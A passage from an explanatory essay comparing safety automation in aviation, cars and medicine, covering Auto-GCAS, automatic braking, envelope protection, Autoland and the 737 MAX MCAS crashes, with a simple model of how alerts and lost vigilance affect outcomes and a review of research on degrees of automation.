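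Some loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if the software were always available. Suppose the software raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the trials, and lost skill lowers detection by six points when it is off, as in Poland. If a clinic uses the software in a share *q* of examinations, the gains and losses balance when 8*q* = 6(1 − *q*), or *q* is about 43 percent. Above that share, patients as a whole benefit. But if experienced doctors gain nothing from the software in ordinary practice, as in Norway, any loss of skill makes their patients worse off. Doctors also need that skill while the software is on, to notice the polyps it misses and dismiss its false alarms.

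The one part of TCAS that is always on is its display of nearby traffic. The FAA reports that some pilots have manoeuvred based on this display alone, without seeing the other aircraft and sometimes against their clearance. It has asked for more training on the problem and reminds pilots to keep looking outside. The display is the part of TCAS most like the polyp software, but it is unknown whether pilots who have it have become worse at spotting traffic by eye.

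## Systems that take the controls

Terrain warnings and collision advisories work only if a pilot acts on them, and pilots sometimes act late, too gently or not at all. A system that flew the manoeuvre itself would avoid those failures but take authority from the crew. Engineers have built systems that take control in fighters, cars and airliners. Several have a good record, but one contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

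### Six warning systems that did not help

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accounts for 75 percent of pilot deaths in the US F-16 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force's research on automatic collision avoidance, told the magazine that engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. The warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

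Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, whereas airline pilots seldom fly towards it except to land. A warning early enough to be useful will therefore often interrupt a fighter pilot's normal flying. Fighter pilots can also black out, because hard turns drain blood from the head, and they can't respond to a warning while incapacitated. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation at 28 seconds.

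In September 2014, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS), which flies the recovery if the pilot has not acted.

### How Auto-GCAS flies the recovery

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the computer works out the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial sensors and repeats the same calculation continuously. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the steps:

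1. The computer simulates a recovery that starts now. The simulated aircraft continues on its path for a short delay, rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g and then climbs. The simulation accounts for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
2. It scans the map around the aircraft's path and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This reduces the terrain to a profile, like a side view of the ground ahead.
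3. It compares the simulated recovery with the profile, allowing for errors in both. If the recovery clears the terrain, the computer does nothing.
4. When the simulated path touches the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery for real. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls 5 g until the aircraft is clear and returns control to the pilot.

TAWS projects the aircraft's current path, whereas Auto-GCAS projects the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery maneuver. An F-16 can therefore dive straight at a mountain without triggering Auto-GCAS, as long as the maneuver would still avoid the mountain.

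Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, lists three design criteria in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, so the system should manoeuvre only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. The second is not to impede the pilot's mission, and the third is to prevent collisions. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because pilots had already switched off warnings that got in their way, and the system can't prevent collisions if they switch it off too.

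### Why it can save an unconscious pilot

In one rescue, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn and his F-16 fell towards the ground while his instructor watched from another aircraft. Air Combat Command reports that he was less than four seconds from death when the F-16 automatically rolled upright and climbed. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, he regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled back harder on the stick.

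A simple calculation shows why no warning could have done this. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots with its wings level, so it loses 422 feet per second. A 5 g pull-up from that dive takes about 730 feet. Any delay before the pull-up adds to the height needed:

| Who flies the recovery | Delay before the pull-up (seconds) | Height at which the recovery or warning must start (feet) |
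|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS, acting half a second before the last possible moment | 0.5 | 940 |
| A pilot who reacts in two seconds | 2 | 1,570 |
| A pilot who reacts in five seconds | 5 | 2,840 |
| A pilot who has just blacked out | 28 | 12,500 |

In the last case, the warning would have to sound more than two miles above the ground, where it would interrupt almost every dive. Even then, it would help only if the pilot woke up in time to hear it and knew what to do.

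### How acting late limits unwanted recoveries

The developers found out by experiment how late the system could act. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that researchers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The researchers measured available reaction time, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground.

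Burns said pilots did not want to go below about 1.5 seconds. The team therefore designed Auto-GCAS to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. A pilot who intends to pull up will nearly always have done so by then. If the aircraft is still diving, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else.

Acting late reduces interventions on safe flights but not on dangerous ones. A warning cannot be as selective, because it has to come early enough for the pilot to react, when many pilots who need no help are still diving.

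The separation is not perfect. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, counted three nuisance recoveries in 1,000 hours of flying by his unit. That is probably more than 100 times the rate of unwanted terrain alerts among UK airline crews, though fighters spend far more time near the ground. Early users also complained of recoveries during strafing, in which the pilot dives to fire at a target on the ground. The same pilot said these happened mainly when pilots flew slower, faster or steeper than planned.

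### Override and trust

Auto-GCAS takes full control of the flight path for a few seconds, but the pilot can still affect what happens. Two chevrons on the head-up display move together as the aircraft nears the point where the automatic recovery begins, so the pilot can pull up first. During the recovery, the pilot can pull harder than the autopilot, as the first pilot the system saved did, reaching 7 g. The pilot can also override the system or switch it off.

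Pilots insisted on final authority, so an early test version let them override the system at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that extensive testing and discussions with F-22 pilots changed the development team's mind about how much override to allow, but does not give the reason. One likely problem is that a disoriented pilot may feel certain that a correct recovery is wrong and override it.

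Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work, could anticipate it from the chevrons, and would have flown much the same recovery themselves. They knew the system well, so other pilots may have been slower to trust it. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could trust it too much and fly more aggressively because they expected it to save them, but did not measure whether this happened.

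### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto-GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither source gives a date for its count, and the current total may be higher.

Both organisations have an interest in reporting a high number, and some of the pilots might have recovered without help, but the student who blacked out almost certainly would not have. The laboratory's other figure, that the system can prevent 98 percent of CFIT deaths in the F-16, is weaker evidence because it comes from a comparison with past accidents. A fall in the accident rate per flight hour would be more convincing. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) states that the system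 significantly reduced CFIT in fighters where warnings had failed, but gives no rates.

The military has extended the system to the F-35, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Automatic recovery in civil aircraft

In FAA-sponsored research, LeClair and colleagues studied how light aircraft could use the same idea. They connected NASA's collision avoidance software to a commercially available autopilot and made 53 test flights. The system avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents and caused few nuisance recoveries, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in the software. The researchers would require that the pilot be able to disconnect the system and take over at once, because an erroneous recovery could create a danger where there was none.

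Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they have to start a recovery much earlier than an F-16 does. LeClair and colleagues found that choosing among several escape routes, instead of always pulling straight up, may make up for much of this disadvantage.

Large airliners would gain less from a system that acts at the last moment. In the FAA's ridge test, nearly all of the warning time was needed for the climb, and an autopilot would take just as long to climb. Automation would mainly help when crews do not respond, as at Mount Salak. But if spoofed GPS signals triggered a recovery, the system would fly it unless it could detect that the data were wrong. Airline pilots can ignore a false "PULL UP" at cruising altitude.

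Some researchers want to make automatic interventions less abrupt. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), about work on a research F-16, describes a shift from switching between pilot and autopilot to methods that adjust the pilot's commands. These often use a control barrier function, *b*, which is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. In the simplest version, the computer changes the pilot's command only as much as it must to keep:

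d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*kb*

If *b* is the height above a minimum altitude and *k* is 0.5 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 500 feet per second, and one 100 feet above it at up to 50. The pilot keeps some control throughout, but the computer may start to interfere earlier than Auto-GCAS would. Altunkaya and Özkol adjusted the function according to the aircraft's speed and angle so that the recovery came late and at full strength. Their design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives.

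### Warnings and automatic braking in cars

Cars allow a more direct comparison between warning and acting, because manufacturers have sold millions with each kind of system. Forward collision warning alerts drivers that they are about to hit the vehicle in front. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared crash rates for cars with and without each system. Occupational Health & Safety's *Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (2018) gives her results. Autoblog (2022) reports a similar comparison by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator:

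| Reduction in rear-end crashes (percent) | Warning alone | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all crashes | 27 | 50 |
| IIHS, crashes with injuries | 20 | 56 |
| PARTS, all crashes | 16 | 49 |
| PARTS, crashes with injuries | 19 | 53 |

Warnings alone therefore accounted for between a third and just over half of the total reduction in crashes. Based on the PARTS figures, automatic braking prevented about 39 percent of the crashes that warnings did not prevent.

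PARTS's newest study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), again found a 49 percent reduction with automatic braking. It has no estimate for warnings alone, because few newer models have only a warning. The study compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind, which their own brakes could not prevent. Cars with automatic braking hit another vehicle 115,248 times and were struck 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the ratio was 0.76. These raw counts imply a 58 percent reduction. Adjusting for differences in drivers, roads and vehicles, which on balance favored the equipped cars, lowered the estimate to 49 percent.

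IIHS faced a similar difficulty because carmakers often sold collision warnings together with other safety features. *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reported that the warning alone reduced injury crashes by only 6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The benefit of braking is consistent across these studies, but the size of the benefit from warnings is much less certain.

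Systems that take the controls do not always help much. PARTS found that lane departure warnings reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes by 2 percent, which could be due to chance. The reduction was 5 percent when vehicles also had automatic steering, but the confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by 9 percent.

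Truck drivers seem to make better use of warnings. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* reports that in crashes that still happened, trucks with either system slowed by more than half between the alert or automatic braking and the impact. This may be partly because truck drivers drive for a living, and airline pilots have far more training still.

### Flight envelope protection

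A flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. In airliners with envelope protection, the pilot's controls send commands to computers, which move the control surfaces and limit any command that would take the aircraft outside that range. On an Airbus, a pilot can pull the sidestick fully back, and the computers will raise the nose as far as they can without stalling the aircraft. Boeing's 777 and 787 let the pilot exceed the limits by applying more force to the controls.

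A system that prevents stalls can help a crew fly the escape manoeuvre, because they do not have to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Pilots can no longer stall the aircraft, which almost none would want to do, but they have a better chance of clearing the terrain.

Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports that the fourth generation of jets, which introduced envelope protection, has a 91 percent lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the third. The rate of loss-of-control accidents that destroyed the aircraft is 89 percent lower. Fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

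Other differences between the generations may explain part of it. Airbus pioneered this technology in airliners and has an interest in showing that it works. Newer jets have better displays and engines, and they may fly more often for airlines with better training. Envelope protection cannot by itself explain their clean recent CFIT record, which suggests that other improvements helped too. The protection probably accounts for much of the reduction in stalls, but not necessarily the full 91 percent.

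This kind of automation also depends on its sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the computers turned off stall protection, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. This resembles Bainbridge's warning that people have to take over when conditions are worst. In 2008, false angle-of-attack data made the computers of another A330, Qantas Flight 72, push the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The pilots regained control and landed in Western Australia.

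### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland takes over an entire flight, and is mainly for private aircraft whose only pilot has become incapacitated. It can start by itself, or anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. It then chooses an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands (Ryan 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), and it had one recorded activation in a real emergency. That was in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado and Autoland started automatically. The operator said the two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose to leave Autoland on. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

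One success in one use is weak evidence of how reliable the system is. A system that worked only 5 percent of the time would still have a one in 20 chance of succeeding on its first use. Test flights and certification are better evidence for now. But for a passenger who cannot fly, the alternative is usually a crash, so even a moderately reliable system would be a large improvement.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

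Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on each one the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. When the nose was very high, they produced extra lift that made the control column easier to pull. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds to push the nose down. Two sensors measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. If the sensor still showed a high angle five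 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again, with no limit on the number of times.

On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company expected crews to treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, an older problem for which they had a checklist, and to turn off two cutout switches.

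Those switches would probably have saved the aircraft. The previous evening, a different crew had flown it with the same fault, turned the switches off and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 had the same authority, but apparently did not recognise the problem. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The NTSB later criticised Boeing's assessment for not considering how several alarms at once would affect pilots.

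After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded crews of the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, which stopped MCAS but also cut off the electric trim. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but at high speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They had left the engines near takeoff thrust, which added to the speed. The terrain warning sounded "DON'T SINK" although the pilots were already trying to climb. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff.

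Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle is high, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

### Which systems took control from the crew

All of these systems take some authority, but their effects on effective control differ:

| System | Authority it takes | How the operator can override it | Effect on the operator's effective control |
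|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | The flight path, for a few seconds | Override or switch off | Rises |
| Automatic braking | The brakes, just before a crash | Varies by model | Usually rises |
| Envelope protection | Commands outside the safe range, throughout the flight | Not in normal operation on an Airbus; extra force on a Boeing | Usually rises, but can fall when sensor data are wrong |
| Autoland | The rest of the flight | Switch off | Rises if the pilot is incapacitated |
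| Original MCAS | The stabiliser, repeatedly | Trim switches, then cutout switches | Fell sharply when the sensor failed |

Auto-GCAS increases a pilot's control even when the pilot is unconscious. The pilot switched it on before takeoff and intended to come home, and the system made that outcome more likely by taking over when the pilot could no longer fly.

MCAS took control from the pilots in both senses, moving the stabiliser against their commands and greatly reducing their chance of keeping the aircraft in the air. They could in principle override it, but the Lion Air crew did not know what was moving the stabiliser. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew, but by the time they used the cutout switches, they could no longer turn the manual trim wheel.

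## What the successful designs share

Terrain warnings can raise a pilot's effective control only by changing what the pilot knows and when, because they do not move any controls. A simple model roughly estimates how large that gain might be and how much reliance on the alert would cancel it.

### A model of escape

Consider only the flights that are heading for terrain. The crew notice and correct the danger unaided with probability *d*. If they miss it, the alert sounds in time with probability *h*, and they then respond properly with probability *r*. They crash only if they miss the danger and the alert also fails to save them, so:

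Chance of escape = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *hr*)

Suppose, using hypothetical values, that *d* is 0.9, *h* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.5. Without the alert, the crew escape 90 percent of the time. With it, they escape about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.525). The alert prevents nearly half of the crashes even though half of the crews respond badly, and the pilots keep the same authority as before.

Now suppose that crews come to rely on the alert and watch the terrain less carefully, so that *d* falls to 0.8. The chance of escape is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.525, or 89.5 percent, which is slightly worse than having no alert. The break-even value, *d*′, is the one at which crews with the alert crash exactly as often as crews without it did:

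(1 − *d*′)(1 − *hr*) = 1 − *d*

*d*′ = 1 − 0.1 / 0.525 ≈ 0.81

Crews with the alert could therefore miss 19 percent of dangers instead of 10 before they would be better off without it. The margin depends heavily on how well they respond:

| Proper responses (*r*) | Escape if *d* stays at 0.9 (percent) | Escape if *d* falls to 0.8 (percent) | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 0.88 |
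| 0.5 | 94.8 | 89.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 0.31 |

Bainbridge's ironies of automation correspond to a fall in *d*. In the model, as in her account, a helpful machine can leave people worse off, but the model also shows how far *d* must fall for that to happen. If crews respond well to alerts, they could miss more than two-thirds of dangers and still be safer than without the system. Rehearsing the escape manoeuvre therefore protects against complacency as well as slow responses. The worst case is an alert that crews rely on but seldom obey, because even a small loss of vigilance then outweighs the benefit.

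The accident record suggests that airline crews stayed well above the break-even point. Accidents fell, even though the counts include any harm from reliance on the warnings. Honeywell estimated that GPWS cut the risk to about a third of its earlier level. On that estimate, *hr* was about two-thirds if vigilance did not change, and higher if vigilance fell.

Nobody seems to have measured *d* for terrain. Honeywell's recordings start only 20 seconds before an alert, so they cannot show whether crews have become less watchful on ordinary flights. There is more evidence from cars. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than those driving by hand. But those drivers had handed over the driving, whereas a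 terrain warning leaves the crew with all their usual work.

### Nine features against the cases

In the table, a case counts as evidence against a feature explaining success if the design worked without the feature or failed despite having it.

| Feature | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Terrain warnings, TCAS | Auto-GCAS and automatic braking worked without it; six F-16 warning systems failed with it |
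| Independent sensor | Radio altimeter, satellite altitude | Polyp software uses the same video as the doctor |
| Rare use | Terrain warnings, TCAS, Auto-GCAS | Envelope protection is always on |
| A hazard nobody wants | Terrain, other aircraft | Six F-16 warning systems |
| A single simple response | Escape manoeuvre, braking | Tennessee helicopter, Lion Air |
| Enough time | TWA Flight 514, Cali and Washington, where crews had too little | Mount Salak and Islamabad, where crews had enough |
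| Few unwanted alerts | Auto-GCAS compared with earlier F-16 warnings | TCAS advisories are rare, but many crews respond poorly |
| Override | Auto-GCAS, the flight before Lion Air 610 | Mount Salak, Airbus envelope protection |
| Everyday practice left intact | Terrain warnings compared with Polish endoscopy | Envelope protection, Norwegian endoscopy |

Every feature has at least one case against it, so none of them guarantees success. Some are still much more useful than others.

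### Advice and override

Leaving the action to the pilot does little by itself to explain why terrain warnings succeeded, though it is their most obvious feature. Six advisory systems did not change the F-16 accident rate, but Auto-GCAS then succeeded by taking control of the aircraft. In cars, automatic braking prevented far more crashes than warnings alone.

The advantage of advice is that a person can keep bad data from affecting the controls. In the model, a system that flies the recovery itself makes *r* nearly 1 and raises the chance of escape to 99.5 percent. But the model covers only flights in danger, and on any other flight an automatic recovery can only do harm.

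For airliners, that harm could easily outweigh the benefit. Based on the enhanced system's early record, the remaining CFIT risk was no more than about one accident per 20 million flights. An automatic system that prevented all of those accidents would still make flying more dangerous if it caused more than one crash per 20 million flights. Fighter pilots have much more to gain, since CFIT causes three-quarters of pilot deaths in the F-16.

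Override works well only when the automation is wrong and the operator recognizes it. The MAX pilots were right that the nose should not be going down, and the evening before the Lion Air crash, a crew with the same fault cut off MCAS and landed safely. At Mount Salak, however, the captain silenced a correct terrain warning. Crews about to hit terrain are usually wrong about their position. Designers have to decide how easy to make override without knowing whether the operator will be right.

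Xu (2021), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, a review of cockpit automation, explains that Airbus's computers stop pilots from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose beyond 30, while Boeing lets pilots exceed its limits in an emergency. People have argued over the two approaches for years, but Xu concludes that there are too few accidents to say which is better. Both makers' aircraft have very low accident rates, so a strong override cannot be essential to a good safety record.

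Pilots can judge better when to intervene if they can see how close the machine is to its limit. Auto-GCAS shows this with two chevrons that move toward each other before a recovery. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) point out in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* that many autopilots instead disconnect when they reach their limits, which can return control to the pilot at the worst possible moment. They tested displays of how much capacity the aircraft's actuators, which move the control surfaces, had left after a fault. In one version, the pilot used the display to decide when to take over. In another, the autopilot kept flying and the pilot helped it by estimating two of its settings. Both versions kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and left more capacity in reserve. The participants were one airline pilot and several students, so the result is preliminary.

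### Independent errors

An alert helps most when it works in the cases the crew miss. The *h* in the model is therefore the chance of a timely alert on those flights, which may be lower than on flights in general.

An alert helps less if it relies on the same barometric altimeter as the crew. Bateman estimated that altimeter errors contributed to a quarter of CFIT accidents. Suppose a quarter of the dangers crews miss come from a wrong pressure setting, and an alert using the same altimeter fails in all of those cases. Then *h* falls from 0.95 to about 0.71, and the chance of escape falls from 94.8 to 93.6 percent. The break-even value of *d* also rises from 0.81 to about 0.84, so a smaller loss of vigilance would cancel the alert's benefit.

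A system can avoid sharing its operator's errors even without separate sensors. Polyp software analyses the same video as the doctor, but in trials it helped doctors find more adenomas because it could point out things on the screen that they had overlooked. On the approach to Paris, by contrast, the co-pilot's checks did not help because they relied on the same wrong pressure setting.

A warning system can also lose its independence after certification. With satellite altitude, the terrain computer no longer depended on the pilots' pressure setting, but where spoofing is common, one counterfeit signal can now mislead both the navigation system and the warning system. MCAS had a different weakness, which was that it relied on a single sensor without checking it against the other one. Independent data are among the better-supported features on the list, but the important question is whether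 the machine and the operator are likely to be wrong at the same time.

### Time and a simple response

Giving operators enough time to respond is the closest thing to a strict requirement for a system that only warns. The crews of TWA Flight 514 and the jet at Washington had full authority and a working aircraft, but seven seconds and about one second, respectively, were too little. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper on keeping people in control of automated systems, makes a similar point about finance, where trading algorithms could destabilise a market before traders could react, making the traders' authority meaningless.

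The time needed to respond depends on who has to act. Auto-GCAS can wait until less than a second remains because no human has to react. Having enough time does not guarantee a good response, since the crews at Mount Salak and near Islamabad had it and still crashed.

A single rehearsed response saves time because the crew do not have to work out what is wrong. It suits terrain warnings especially well because climbing is nearly always the right response. With TCAS, the right response may be to climb or descend, but the units on the two aircraft coordinate so that each crew receives one instruction.

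The response must also be safe in the conditions at the time. The helicopter pilot in Tennessee probably climbed to avoid an obstacle and entered cloud, which his aircraft was not equipped to fly in. Pilots also have to recognise when the rehearsed response applies. Boeing counted on MAX crews to do so after an MCAS fault, but the crews were dealing with several other alarms at the same time. Xu warns that terrain alerts can also overload a busy crew in an emergency, because manufacturers added them to cockpits without fully integrating them with the existing alerts.

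### Unwanted alerts and rare use

A warning is more likely to succeed if operators rarely do on purpose whatever sets it off. Airline pilots, for example, rarely fly fast towards high ground. Some F-16 warnings failed because fighter pilots dive on purpose, even though designers could safely assume that these pilots, like airline pilots, did not want to hit the ground. Drivers often cross lane markings on purpose, which may help explain why lane departure warnings prevented so few crashes.

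A low rate of unwanted alerts is one of the strongest features the successful designs share. Test pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly for its lack of false alarms, and airline pilots distrusted the first GPWS partly because it had so many. In the simulator study of false terrain alerts, many pilots switched the system off after two false alerts.

Pilots' trust in a terrain warning system depends more on how often they hear unwanted alerts than on what share of alerts are genuine. Most terrain alerts are unwanted, but they are normally so rare that pilots can still trust the system. On routes affected by spoofing, unwanted alerts are no longer that rare.

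Rare use also gives crews little practice in responding, which may be one reason so many respond poorly to TCAS. Nor does rare activation make a system safe if pilots do not understand it. Few pilots would ever have noticed MCAS in normal flying, so the Lion Air crew had no experience of it to draw on when it failed.

### Everyday practice

Pilots with terrain warnings still navigate, read the chart and manage the descent themselves, so the skills behind *d* are less likely to fade. Automation that constantly helps with the main task poses a greater risk to skill. After the Polish clinics introduced polyp-detection software, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it.

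What people do with the attention they save also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers' awareness of the situation fell when they turned to other tasks. The risk is greater with highly automated driving because it allows drivers to look away from the road. Drivers using adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance, still have to watch the road.

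Macnamara (2026) gives a reason for caution in applying older findings to newer systems. Researchers first studied over-reliance on automation using simple machines that followed fixed rules. People may place even more unjustified trust in artificial intelligence that adapts to its inputs and imitates an expert. Polyp software resembles such AI more than a terrain warning does.

The Norwegian study, however, found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using the software. Envelope protection is always on, yet fatal loss-of-control accidents are far less common on the generation of jets that introduced it, even counting Air France Flight 447. Losing practice is therefore a drawback to weigh against the benefit, and how serious it is depends on how often the machine fails and the operator must do the task alone.

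### Stages of automation and the laboratory evidence

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

A terrain display gathers information and partly analyses it. A "terrain" caution completes the analysis, and a "PULL UP" warning also specifies the action, but the pilot still carries it out. Auto-GCAS automates all four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Dividing these functions into "advisory" and "automatic" therefore groups showing pilots where the hill is with telling them what to do about it.

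Much of the laboratory research suggests that extending automation to later stages improves results while the automation works but makes them worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

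The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one thing rises or falls with another:

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 |

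The benefit was clearer than the costs. Of the 11 studies that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The method used rankings, so it could not show how large the effects were.

The harms seemed greatest when the machine began choosing actions instead of only analysing information. Among six experiments that compared the two kinds of design, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured that performance, so the number is much weaker evidence than it looks.

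If the line matters, "PULL UP" is on the riskier side of it, yet terrain warnings have a good record. This is probably because a terrain warning is silent on nearly every flight, so crews are already managing without it, whereas participants in the experiments used the automation continuously and then lost it. If the warning fails, the crew's chance of escape in the model falls back to *d*, which is no worse than before unless they had been relying on it.

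An older kind of experiment gives some support for leaving the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Participants responded faster to a separate monitoring task with this partial automation than with full automation, and they tracked better with either form of automation than by hand.

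### Nuclear plant crews

The trade-off may be weaker among professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students. Those four showed little sign of the trade-off. Three of them measured situation awareness, and none of those three found that it changed with the degree of automation. Of the four, only the study of airline pilots found a clear benefit in routine performance.

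Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with four degrees of automation, starting with manual operation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found none of the expected effects on workload or on performance during failures.

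One result did fit the trade-off. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), the operators' own ratings indicated more difficulty with being "out of the loop", or losing touch with the process, as automation increased. These ratings deserve some weight because experienced operators may notice a risk before it affects their performance.

Wickens and colleagues had several objections to the nuclear study. It had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a real effect. It did not measure routine performance. Its test of awareness asked operators which readings were important, but not what the readings were. Most importantly, the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the system helping the crew fails, but in this study that system kept working and one of the plant's valves failed instead.

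This last objection is convincing, and it suggests that both sides may be right. A failed valve is like a mountain ahead of an aircraft with a working terrain system, so better automation should help. A failure of the support system is more like the approach to Paris, where the terrain warning stayed silent and the crew had to manage alone. In the model, the nuclear experiment tested the chance of escape when the alert works, while the lumberjack effect concerns whether *d* has fallen when the alert doesn't work.

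In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still caution designers that there is little evidence for the trade-off in complex work. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open. For now, the laboratory results are a good reason to check for a loss of unaided performance, but they do not show that every increase in automation must cause one.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that designers have wrongly treated control as zero-sum. He traces the mistake to a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On a single scale like this, more automation always means less human control.

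Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replaces the scale with two separate dimensions, one for automation and one for human control, so a design can be high on both. His examples include surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. He also warns that excessive automation can leave people unable to intervene, as with MCAS, and that excessive human control can leave them free to make fatal mistakes that a machine could have prevented. The review *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) adds that the right balance depends on the situation, including how fast someone must act and how much people need to learn from doing the task.

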